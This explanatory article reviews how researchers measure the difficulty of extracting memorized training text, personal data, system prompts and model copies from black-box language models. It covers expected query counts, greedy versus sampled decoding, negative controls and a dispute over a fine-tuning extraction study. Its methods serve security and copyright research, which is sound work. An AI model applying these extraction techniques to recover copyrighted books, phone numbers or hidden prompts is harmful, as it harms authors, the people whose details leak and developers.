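# How hard it is to extract protected content from black-box AI systems, and how that difficulty is measured

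## What is being extracted, and why count the queries?

In AI security, extraction means recovering protected content through a model's outputs. The content may be a page of a novel from the training data, somebody's phone number, instructions that a company wants kept secret, or a working copy of the model itself. Most people who might attempt extraction have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves.

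Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, recovered hundreds of passages of training text word for word by querying GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on scrapes of the public internet. The passages included names, phone numbers, email addresses, chat logs, code and 128-bit identifiers. Each of these appeared in only one training document, so repetition across documents does not explain the result.

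That showed that extraction is possible, but not how much effort the next passage would take. Researchers mostly measure this effort by counting queries. A query is one request to the model together with the whole response it generates.

### How a model picks its words

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model starts again from the longer text. With y(v) for the score of token v, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give the formula as

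P(v) = e^(y(v)/T) / Σ e^(y(u)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. T is the temperature. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities apply. If one token scores a point higher than another, it is then about 2.7 times as likely. At T = 0.5 it is 7.4 times as likely, and at T = 2 only 1.6 times. As T approaches zero the top token always wins, which is greedy decoding, and the same input should then always give the same output. Top-k truncation is a separate control: it discards all but the k most probable tokens and rescales the rest. Top-p does the same with a share of the total probability in place of a fixed number of tokens.

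The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If each of fifty tokens has a probability of 0.9, the passage has a probability of about 1 in 194. Software therefore usually adds the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

How much of this a customer can see or set depends on the seller. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, describes a temperature between 0 and 2, a top-p setting, and log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position. Google added log-probabilities for its Gemini models on its cloud platform in 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, compared several such services and found that GPT-4 and Gemini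 gave probabilities for 20 candidates and Microsoft's Azure for five. Anthropic's Claude gave no probabilities but let users control the sampling, and OpenAI's GPT-5 allowed neither.

The newest flagship models are closer to GPT-5 in this respect. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probability settings whenever the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra cannot run without reasoning, though the smaller GPT-6 Luna can. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and the service returns an error if the caller tries to write the opening of the model's answer. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* requires temperature to be 1.0 or unset, top-p to be at least 0.99 or unset, and top-k to be unset. An outsider who queries these models therefore gets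 only text, generated at a temperature they did not choose. This affects measurement because much of the research assumes more access. For instance, Liu and colleagues evaluate an interface that shows top-token probabilities and lets the auditor control the sampling.

### Memorization and extraction

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization from extraction, two words people often use for the same thing. A model has memorized a particular piece of training data if its weights encode that data in some form, and extraction occurs when the model reproduces the text in its output. A model has to have memorized a passage before anyone can extract it, but it may not be possible to extract everything the model has memorized.

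A successful extraction is therefore stronger evidence about a model's weights than a failed one. If a model produces a long enough passage of a book word for word, and the prompt did not supply it, memorization is a far more plausible explanation than chance. Cooper gives the field's minimum length as 50 tokens, roughly 37 words. If the model produces no such passage, the weights may hold no copy, but the prompt may also have been poor, the sampling unlucky, or the model trained to behave like a chatbot. Cooper notes that chatbot-trained models tend not to emit training data under the standard procedure, though researchers have extracted it from them by other means. A failed extraction shows that one procedure failed on one model, which does not establish that the weights hold no copy.

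### Three kinds of target

Researchers have measured the extraction of training text more than that of any other target. The length of the passage depends on why it is protected. Liu and colleagues use long sequences for copyrighted paragraphs and short ones for personal details. They also point out that a famous copyrighted book may be easy to predict, even for a model that learned little about it from the training set in question, and that this predictability doesn't give anyone permission to distribute the book.

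In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's answers to recover its parameters or copy its behaviour. In the second approach, described in RAND's *Model Extraction*, the attacker collects thousands of questions and answers from the target and trains a copy on them for a fraction of the original cost. RAND rates the difficulty as low to moderate where no safeguards such as query limits are in place. Success is a matter of degree because copies vary in quality, whereas an extracted phone number is either right or wrong. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also describes attempts to copy a model's function and infer sensitive attributes in the same operation.

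The third target is hidden text, which need not be in the model's weights. One example is a system prompt, the instructions a developer places ahead of the user's message. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies, report that developers increasingly treat these prompts as intellectual property. They explain that the prompts are hard to guard because the system prompt, the user's message and any retrieved documents all reach the model as tokens in one sequence, and current models have no mechanism that enforces a boundary between them.

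Reasoning is another kind of hidden text. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that customers cannot see these tokens through the interface, though they are billed for them. The programmer Ronacher observes that the tokens are ordinary text, which software routes away from the user. Anthropic has a refusal category for attempts to obtain them, named "reasoning_extraction".

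Counting the queries until an attack succeeds makes more sense for a system prompt than for a model's reasoning. An attacker can keep trying to extract the same system prompt, which can stay unchanged across a thousand queries, whereas the reasoning is generated anew each time and the target changes with every try.

These kinds of content are protected for different reasons. Copyright covers the novel and the news article, while privacy and data protection cover the phone number. Weights, system prompts and reasoning are closer to trade secrets, which are valuable because competitors don't have them. A single measure of extraction difficulty won't suit all three equally well. A leaked phone number can harm its owner whether extracting it took one query or a thousand, but a reader who wants a novel can compare the cost of extracting it with the price of buying it.

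### Why a yes-or-no test says little

The most common test is to give the model the first part of a passage from its training data, decode greedily, and record whether or not the rest comes out. Hayes and colleagues show how this goes wrong with an example from Pythia 12B, an open model. They supplied 50 tokens and looked for the next 50. The model ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens. The correct 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the output never returned to the original. The test recorded a failure, even though sampling at temperature 1 from the top 40 tokens had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage. A user who kept sampling this way would need about six queries on average.

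The test can also err in the opposite direction. Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.6. Each is then the most likely next token, so greedy decoding returns the passage every time and the test records a success. Sampling at temperature 1 returns it only about once in 124 billion queries, so the test result is nearly useless to someone using a service that fixes the temperature at 1.

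A tester also cannot always make the system give the same answer to the same query. OpenAI's API reference describes a seed setting, now deprecated, that requests the same output each time, but states that this is not guaranteed. When the answers vary, a tester can usefully estimate how often the passage appears, or equivalently how many queries an attacker should expect to make.

### The work factor, and effort in bits

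In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* called this quantity the "work factor", a term borrowed from the analysis of physical security. It is the effort needed to get around a protection, which the designer should compare with the resources of a likely attacker. The paper's example, in a passage that Levchenko (2017) reprints for students in *Principles*, is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may be adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second could try them all in less than half a second.

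They still had doubts about the idea, because attackers often get in by finding a mistake in the implementation, and nobody can reliably say how long that search will take. Smith (2012) reviewed the 1975 principles and found that most analysts had since adopted the work factor and applied it to a broader range of attacks, but that the figures for different kinds of attack often cannot be compared. For example, guessing a key and scanning a network for a weak server both involve trial and error, but they take different kinds of effort.

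Both worries carry over to language models. An attacker can send the same prompt repeatedly, which is like guessing a password, and the number of queries this takes is easy to calculate. But the attacker can also search for a better prompt, which is like looking for a flaw in the system, and finding one can make that calculation irrelevant.

Unlike a failed password guess, a failed query to a model rules nothing out. Someone guessing passwords can cross off each failure and, on average, finds the right one about halfway through the list. If queries to a model are independent, each has the same chance of success, and the expected number of queries is one divided by that chance.

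Because these counts range so widely, it helps to express them in bits, as cryptographers do with key strength. The security level in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the expected query count, so each extra bit doubles the expected number of queries. Liu and colleagues apply this unit to language models by asking whether an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average, where b is the security level.

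| Security level | Expected queries | Time at 1,000 queries a second | Price at $0.0024 a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 1 second | $2.50 |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes | $2,500 |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 35 years | $2.6 billion |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 trillion years | $2.9 × 10²¹ |

The price is illustrative. It uses Anthropic's rates for Claude Fable 5.2 ($8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens) and assumes 50 tokens in and 50 out. A real bill would be higher because this price leaves out the model's reasoning, which users cannot switch off.

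A given number of bits also gives more protection here than it does in an encryption key. An attacker who holds an encrypted file can test keys on private machines as fast as money allows. Queries to a hosted model pass through the provider's gateway, which Zhou and colleagues describe as identifying the caller, enforcing rate limits and charging by the token. Hayes and colleagues suggest using these controls by estimating how many queries an attacker can afford and making sure that extracting the passage takes more. This works only if the limit holds across all the accounts one attacker can open.

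### What any count depends on

An expected query count depends on the attacker. Security researchers describe the attacker in a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Without a threat model, two correct counts for the same passage and model can differ enormously.

The attacker's prior knowledge probably matters most. The standard test gives the attacker the opening of the target passage, which is realistic for someone who has the first page of an article and wants the second, but less so for someone looking for a stranger's address. Cooper criticises a more extreme case. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported recovering up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books from models after further training, but its prompts contained detailed summaries of the target passages. An attacker would need the book to write these prompts, and again to pick the matching fragments out of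 the output and put them in order.

The threat model should also state what the attacker can send and see. In Zhou and colleagues' scheme, a user who can only query the model sees text, and sometimes log-probabilities or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text), and has a query budget. A customer who can also train the model further on new data counts as a separate type of attacker. Cooper adds that anyone making security claims about a deployed system should report what the experiments cost, since cost largely determines whether an attack is practical.

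Finally, the difficulty of extraction depends on whether the attacker can recognize success. Hayes and colleagues point out that an attacker can check a phone or card number by outside means, so a hit on the hundredth query is as useful as one on the first. Without such a check, the attacker has a hundred candidates and can't tell which is real, unless the model repeats the true one more often than the others. Hayes and colleagues call these candidates an anonymity set. The query count is then the size of the set, which protects the target only while nobody can check the candidates one by one.

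## What counts as a successful extraction?

To count the queries needed to extract a passage, an experimenter must first decide which outputs count as that passage. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines a piece of training data as memorized if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model. The definition doesn't specify how close the copy must be or how large a portion is substantial, so the experimenter has to set a numerical threshold for each. The experimenter must also decide how much of the passage the prompt may contain.

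These choices can change the count enormously. Take again the 50-token passage whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9:

| What counts as success | Chance per query | Expected queries |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 tokens, exact | 0.5% | 194 |
| All 50 tokens, at most one wrong | 3.4% | 30 |
| All 50 tokens, at most five wrong | 62% | 1.6 |
| First 10 tokens only, exact | 35% | 2.9 |

The model, prompt and passage are the same in every row. The two middle rows are based on the assumption that a wrong token doesn't change the chances of getting later tokens right. This overstates the attacker's chance of success, because real outputs often diverge from the passage after a mistake.

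The effect on a real book is smaller but in the same direction. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, calculated how much of *The Da Vinci Code* an attacker could extract from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They gave the model 50 tokens at a time, looked for the next 50, and counted a passage if it had at least a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 queries. Exact copies covered 12.3% of the book. Also counting near-copies, with up to five inserted, deleted or substituted tokens, raised the figure to at least 18.7%.

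Whether a successful extraction should require an exact match depends on the target. An exact-match rule undercounts copied passages from a novel, because a page with two commas missing is still a copy. For phone numbers, allowing any error overcounts, since a number with one wrong digit is useless.

### Why 50 tokens?

A short match may be a coincidence. Suppose a model that has never seen a passage has a 50% chance of guessing each next token from grammar and meaning. It will get ten tokens in a row right about once in a thousand tries, and 50 in a row about once in a quadrillion. This is why the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The exact number is arbitrary, and 40 would probably be enough for most prose.

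Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model completes a passage because the text is predictable rather than memorized. They used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, and tested it on 5,000 Wikipedia passages it had trained on and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and decoded greedily. With ten-token endings, the model completed 7.54% of the passages from its training data, but the false-positive rate, estimated from the later entries, was 1.84%, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions. With 50-token endings, the figures fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to contain text the model had seen.

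Short endings therefore give a higher extraction rate but weaker evidence of memorization. When the same researchers scored each ending by its probability and held the false-positive rate at about 0.1%, the order reversed, and 2.64% of the 50-token endings passed the threshold in excess of that rate, compared with 1.06% of the ten-token endings. A ten-token ending needed a probability above 0.95 to count as evidence of memorization, while a 50-token ending needed only 8.9 in a million, or one success in about 112,000 queries.

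Length is a proxy for unpredictability, and sometimes a poor one. The 128-bit identifiers that Carlini and colleagues recovered from GPT-2 are only 32 hexadecimal digits long, but the chance of guessing one is 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. A list of the months is so predictable that producing it isn't evidence of extraction, however long the list runs.

### How much may the prompt give away?

In the most extreme case, the prompt contains the whole passage and an instruction to repeat it. Cooper and colleagues tried this on the chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B with 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it. The model repeated both sets at the same rate. The standard test is much stricter because it supplies only the opening, but even that can help in ways unrelated to memorization. For instance, the opening might be the start of a numbered list or a refrain.

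Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a rule that limits this help. A passage from the training data counts as memorized only if some prompt shorter than the passage makes the model produce it exactly. They define the adversarial compression ratio as

ACR = |y| / |x*|,

where |y| is the length of the target in tokens and |x*| is the length of the shortest prompt that yields it under greedy decoding. If a six-token prompt produces a 30-token quotation, the ratio is 5. The reasoning is that when more text comes out than went in, the rest must have been in the weights. In their experiments any ratio above 1 counts, though they suggest that one could instead require the model to beat an ordinary compression program on the same text.

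The prompt can be any string of tokens that works, even nonsense. A program searches for one, starting with five tokens, then removing one after each success and adding five after each failure. The search is approximate, so it may miss a shorter prompt and underestimate the ratio.

This rule has the advantage of being less affected by how a model is set up to behave. An instruction not to give famous quotations made a Llama 2 chat model look as though it had forgotten one, but Schwarzschild and colleagues could still compress the quotation. The ratio is not much use for measuring an attacker's effort, however, because the program that searches for a prompt must know the target text in advance and uses the model's weights to guide the search. Once it has found a prompt, greedy decoding returns the passage on the first query, so the expected query count is one. That count leaves out the search,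 which can take hundreds of steps for each prompt length.

The rule also lets in false positives. "Count from 1 to 1000" is a very short prompt with a very long answer, and Schwarzschild and colleagues set such cases aside as a grey area. Cooper and colleagues first reproduced a success from the original paper, the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing the shots you don't take. The same search then also succeeded on a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training. This shows that a short prompt alone does not establish memorization. We can't tell from one example how common such errors are, though, and the original experiments found that text posted online after training generally did not compress.

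### Negative controls

The remedy in all these cases is a negative control, which means running the same procedure on text the model cannot have memorized, such as the later Wikipedia entries. If the procedure appears to extract this unseen text as often as the training text, it is measuring something other than memorization.

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test. Each passage gets a score, such as the probability of its ending. For a candidate passage s and N control passages, they compute

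p(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1).

If a candidate passage scores higher than all 99 controls, its p-value is 1/100. An experimenter who accepts only passages that meet this standard will wrongly accept at most 1% of comparable passages that were not in the training data. A lower false-positive rate requires more controls, and even with 5,000 the lowest rate possible is about 0.02%. The guarantee also depends on the controls resembling the candidates in everything except their presence in the training data.

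That last condition is hard to meet for books. The researchers paired four books from Llama's training data with later books by the same authors, but new books can quote old ones. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", so the researchers had to find and remove such quotations first. Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another book, so the best available control for his work is a looser match, such as recent mysteries by other writers.

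Choosing controls is even harder when the training data are secret. Anyone can search OLMo's training data for a passage, but with a closed model, an outsider usually has to rely on publication dates. A book published after the training cutoff is probably a fair control, unless parts of it appeared earlier, but an older book was not necessarily used in training. A control for one model may not work for the next, which could have trained on it. The usual error is to choose a control that the model has in fact seen. Such a control tends to score high, which raises the score other texts need to count as extracted and so makes false claims of extraction less likely.

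For a single book there is no population to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score of any clean passage in the control book. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and effectively none of *Killer Instinct*. Most of that memorized text is of no use to an attacker. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ queries to obtain with 95% confidence, which at a thousand queries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

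One proposal is to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that scores above the controls and comes out with near certainty within a stated number of queries. The comparison with controls guards against luck and leakage. Somebody has to choose the query limit, and the proposal's figure of 100,000 is only an illustration.

### Completing text that was never there

The cleanest control would be to train the same model twice, once with the passage and once without it. Schwarzschild and colleagues dismiss this as impractical for legal use because retraining a large model costs so much. Researchers have done it with smaller models, though, and removing a passage from the training data does not always stop a model from completing it.

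*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (K. Z. Liu et al., 2025) gives examples of text that a model could still complete after the data were filtered. One prompt lists the first American presidents with their terms of office, and the model continues with Jefferson and Madison. In others, it continues a series of dates through the week, or the alphabet from K. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication on a small OLMo model. The researchers found many documents where the first 25 tokens led the model to produce the next 25, especially software licences and other boilerplate. They then removed every exact copy of 1,000 such sequences from the data and tracked how many a newly trained model could complete.

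There are probably two different reasons why a model can produce text that was deleted from its training data. It can complete a calendar it has never seen by working out that Tuesday follows Monday. With a software licence, deleting one exact wording may leave many copies with a different year or name, and a model that learns from those has still memorized the licence. Cooper and colleagues object that studies that delete text in this way do not account for such near-duplicates. They also think it goes too far to conclude from these studies that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization.

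A model that reproduces a long, distinctive passage seems to have learned it in training, because it can't infer a page of a novel the way it infers the alphabet. But it may have learned the page from a website that quoted it, so even a perfect extraction is weak evidence about which copy the developer used.

### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

In 2026 researchers disagreed about most of these choices over a single paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. In it, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. They cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one. They fine-tuned the models on pairs of summaries and excerpts, then gave them summaries from books left out of the fine-tuning and sampled 100 generations per excerpt. The fine-tuning used other works by the same author for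 30 of the books and only novels by Haruki Murakami for the other 51.

The study's main score is the share of a book's words that fall inside at least one matching run of five or more words. The run can come from any generation and match any part of the book, but five-word overlaps with the prompt are removed first. Before the extra training, GPT-4o averaged 7.36%, and its longest run was 26 words. Afterwards, the three models averaged 35% for the same-author books and 49% for the others, with the highest scores at 85–90%. The longest run in a single generation exceeded 460 words.

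In September, Cooper, who also led the work on matched controls, published a detailed objection that begins with the five-word minimum. Phrases that short are common, and the experiment generated a hundred times the length of each book, which gave it many chances to match them. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the original paper reported coverage of 20–51% even though no generation matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

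Cooper's second complaint is that the prompts reveal parts of the excerpts. The summaries were half as long as the excerpts and kept the characters' names and the order of the sentences. Even after five-word overlaps are removed, a capable model can combine names and phrases from the summary into a sentence that happens to match. Cooper also found that the released code for GPT-4o included an instruction to use every sentence of the summary in order.

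The researchers could have tested for both problems with a negative control, running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, and Cooper faults them for not doing so. They did run a different check, replacing the real books in the extra training with synthetic stories, and described the result as near-zero extraction. Yet in that condition GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, up from 6.3% before any extra training, while its longest run stayed at 18 words. If 19.4% counts as near-zero extraction in this check, it is hard to interpret the same score elsewhere as extraction of a fifth of a book.

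The revised version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* contains evidence on several of these points, though it does not cite Cooper's objection. To estimate how much coverage arises by chance, the researchers compared pairs of unrelated books and found coverage of 0.9%. Comparing each book with text that the trained models had generated for a different book gave 11.1%. They also checked whether summaries that shared more with their excerpts led to longer matches. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, the correlations were all within 0.09 of zero.

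This is an improvement, but it isn't the control Cooper asked for. A summary of one book doesn't help the generated text match a different book, so the 11.1% includes matches from common phrases but not from leakage through the summary. The correlations are based on the longest match for each excerpt, while leakage is mostly a concern for short matches. On average, the summaries contained 57% of the proper nouns in the excerpts, which gives a model plenty of material to reassemble. Still, even if the true floor were twice 11.1%, the average coverage of 49% would be far above it. Much of the coverage is probably memorization, but measuring how much would require running the procedure on books the model hasn't seen.

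The long runs are stronger evidence of extraction. DeepSeek V3.1 produced more than 400 consecutive words of a Joan Didion essay, and Cooper accepts that a model could not plausibly assemble even a 200-word run from a summary. It is less certain where the models learned these runs. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that about 90% of the runs longer than 150 words were missing from two large collections of web text, which they take as evidence of training on whole pirated books. But when they ignored differences in case and punctuation, only about 13% were missing.

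The paper gives no cost, so Cooper estimated one. At OpenAI's discounted price for bulk requests, generating the text with GPT-4o alone would have cost about $11,500, plus roughly $300 for the extra training, or around $140 a book for one of the three models. The estimate may be too low, because Cooper assumed about two million requests and the revised paper's figures imply 2.4 million, or some 30,000 per book. Those requests produced only fragments, so the experiment doesn't show how many queries it would take to extract a novel from beginning to end.

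## How many queries does it take to draw out a known passage?

The number of queries needed to extract a known passage depends on one quantity, the chance that a single query returns it. Hayes and colleagues write this chance as p_z and built what has become the standard method around it. Their attacker holds the text that comes just before the target passage, sends that text as the prompt, and hopes the model will continue with the passage itself. Because the model picks one token at a time, p_z is a product of token probabilities:

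p_z = P(z₁) × P(z₂ | z₁) × … × P(z_k | z₁, …, z_(k−1)),

where z₁ to z_k are the tokens of the passage and every probability also depends on the prompt.

One query fails with probability 1 − p_z. If queries are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p_z)^n, so the attacker gets the passage at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p_z)^n. Requiring this to be at least p and solving for n gives

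n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n queries produce it at least once with probability p or more. The older yes-or-no test is the special case in which n and p both equal 1.

The expected query count, E, has a shorter derivation. The attacker always makes a first query. With probability 1 − p_z it fails, and the attacker has to start over, so E = 1 + (1 − p_z)E, which gives E = 1/p_z.

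The passage that Pythia 12B returned with a probability of 16.2% takes 6.2 queries on average to extract. An attacker needs 4 queries for an even chance of seeing it, 14 for a 90% chance, and 27 for a 99% chance. The average is an unreliable estimate of when the passage will appear, because about three in ten attackers would have it within two queries and a third would still not have it after six.

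For rarer passages, the formula gives simple multiples of the average. An even chance takes about 0.7/p_z queries, a 90% chance 2.3/p_z, and a 99% chance 4.6/p_z. A 99% chance therefore takes less than seven times as many queries as an even chance. Because p_z varies between passages by many orders of magnitude, measuring it correctly matters much more than the choice of p.

### Scoring a passage without generating it

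A tester can estimate p_z by sending the prompt many times and counting the successes, but this is slow when the model rarely produces the passage. A tester who already has the text and the model can instead calculate p_z by feeding in the prompt and the passage together. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the true text so far. The tester takes the probability of the token that actually comes next and adjusts it for the temperature and any truncation. The sum of the logarithms of these adjusted probabilities over the whole passage is the logarithm of p_z.

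This procedure scores the passage without generating any text, so a passage that would appear once in a trillion queries takes no more computation to score than one that appears every time. Cooper and colleagues could therefore work with probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁷ when comparing books. At that scale the computer's rounding makes the leading digits unreliable, so they kept only the power of ten and rounded it up.

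A tester who saves each token's probability from the same pass can also calculate what would happen with a different boundary between prompt and target, or a different temperature, without running the model again.

Hayes and colleagues tested the shortcut formula by having Pythia 6.9B generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages from the Wikipedia portion of the training data. The passages appeared about as often as the formula predicted. A thousand continuations are too few to test a probability of one in a million, so for passages the model very rarely produces, the count depends on the arithmetic being right and the sampler working as specified.

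Scoring can measure extraction but doesn't help carry it out, because the tester must already have the whole passage.

### How the count grows with length

Small differences in the probability a model assigns to each token greatly change the number of queries needed to extract a long passage. The table gives expected query counts for passages whose tokens all have the same probability.

| Probability of each token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 400 tokens (about a page) |
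|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 56 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 169 | 810 million |
| 0.9 | 194 | 38,000 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.8 | 70,000 | 4.9 billion | 6 × 10³⁸ |

Doubling the length of a passage squares the number of queries needed to extract it, or doubles that number when it is expressed in bits. If the probability of each token drops from 0.9 to 0.8, a 50-token passage takes about 360 times as many queries to extract.

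The right-hand column is for an attacker who needs a single query to return the whole page. An attacker who could recognize each correct piece could instead extract 50 tokens, add them to the prompt and move on to the next 50. At a probability of 0.9 per token, the page would then take eight rounds of 194 queries, or about 1,550 in all, instead of 2 × 10¹⁸. But in each round the attacker would have to pick the right continuation out of nearly 200, which is hard with an unfamiliar book.

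Token probabilities also vary more in real passages than in the table. If 49 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one surprising name has a probability of 0.001, extracting the passage takes about 1,600 queries, nearly all of them because of the name. An attacker who already knows the name could insert it into the text and continue from there.

### What greedy decoding misses, and what it exaggerates

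Greedy decoding never returned the 16.2% passage, and Hayes and colleagues found other cases like it, including a Wikipedia article about the Polish village of Wygoda Sierakowska. With greedy decoding, Pythia 12B places the village south-west of Sierakowice, while the article places it to the east. Sampling from the top 40 tokens returns the article's wording 9.74% of the time, or about once in ten queries.

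Hayes and colleagues scored 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which were part of Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B. With sampling and unlimited queries, the figure rose to 9.04%.

The extraction rate stopped at 9.04% because of the sampling rule. Under top-40 truncation, a passage can never appear if it contains even one token outside the top 40, and about 9,000 of the 10,000 passages did. Without truncation, every passage would have some chance of appearing, although for most the chance would be far too small to matter. The ceiling therefore depends on both the model and the sampler, and a service with different settings would have a different one.

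The greedy figure overstates how much someone can extract with only a few queries. With Pythia 2.8B, it took more than 17 queries per passage for 1.3% of passages, the greedy figure, to have an even chance of appearing, and more than 169 for the same share to have a 99.9% chance. If a service sampled its answers and cut users off after ten queries, they could reliably extract almost none of these passages.

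The choice of test can change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size also trained on this data, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under sampling at every number of queries that Hayes and colleagues tried.

Both tests extracted more text from larger models. The greedy rate rose from 0.76% for Pythia 1B to 3.07% for Pythia 12B, and the rate with unlimited queries reached 16.07% for the larger model. Extraction also took fewer queries. The share of passages with a 90% chance of appearing exceeded the greedy rate after 150 queries for Pythia 1B and after only 40 for Pythia 12B, even though the 12B model's greedy rate was higher. Phone numbers that occurred more often in the training data were also easier to extract, and greedy decoding undercounted them by a wider margin.

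Hayes and colleagues also considered whether so many queries might produce a passage by luck. As a negative control, they scored 10,000 emails the model had not seen, from a dataset for testing spam filters. With 500,000 queries each, 0.3% of the unseen passages had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. The gap is too wide for luck to explain most of the extractions, though 0.3% isn't a precise false-positive rate because the two collections may differ in how predictable their text is.

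In their copyright paper *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) repeat the criticism of greedy decoding and cite estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. That range is too wide to be much use in assessing any particular work.

### The same measurement on whole books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied the method to individual books, testing 200 of them on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training.

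The procedure takes a window of 100 tokens, uses the first 50 as the prompt and scores the other 50. It then moves forward ten characters and repeats, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. A passage counts as extractable if p_z is at least 0.1%, meaning it would take 1,000 queries or fewer on average to extract. The result for a book is its coverage, the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extractable passage.

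The table shows coverage under stricter limits for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta over its training data.

| Model and book | 100 queries or fewer | 10 or fewer | 2 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
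| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on both books. Llama 3.1 70B's average extraction rate on randomly chosen passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%, but its coverage of *Harry Potter* and *1984* was almost complete. An attacker would need four or fewer queries per passage for more than half of *1984*. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2% even at the 1,000-query limit.

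How much of a book a model memorizes depends partly on the book's popularity and the model's size, but also on training choices. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 3.9% and 5.8% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Among Llama models of similar size, newer versions generally memorized more than older ones.

These figures don't describe books in general, because the researchers chose half of the titles by hand, including plaintiffs' works and popular novels that they expected to find memorized. Each character also falls within roughly twenty overlapping passages and counts as covered if just one of them is extractable, so someone who started at an arbitrary point in the book would often need more queries than the table suggests.

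Longer prompts greatly increased coverage for some books. For Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of preceding text to nearly 80% with 800 tokens. The gains levelled off for the books in the training data, and coverage of a novel published in 2025 stayed at zero apart from its copyright notice and similar boilerplate. None of that novel's own prose had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion.

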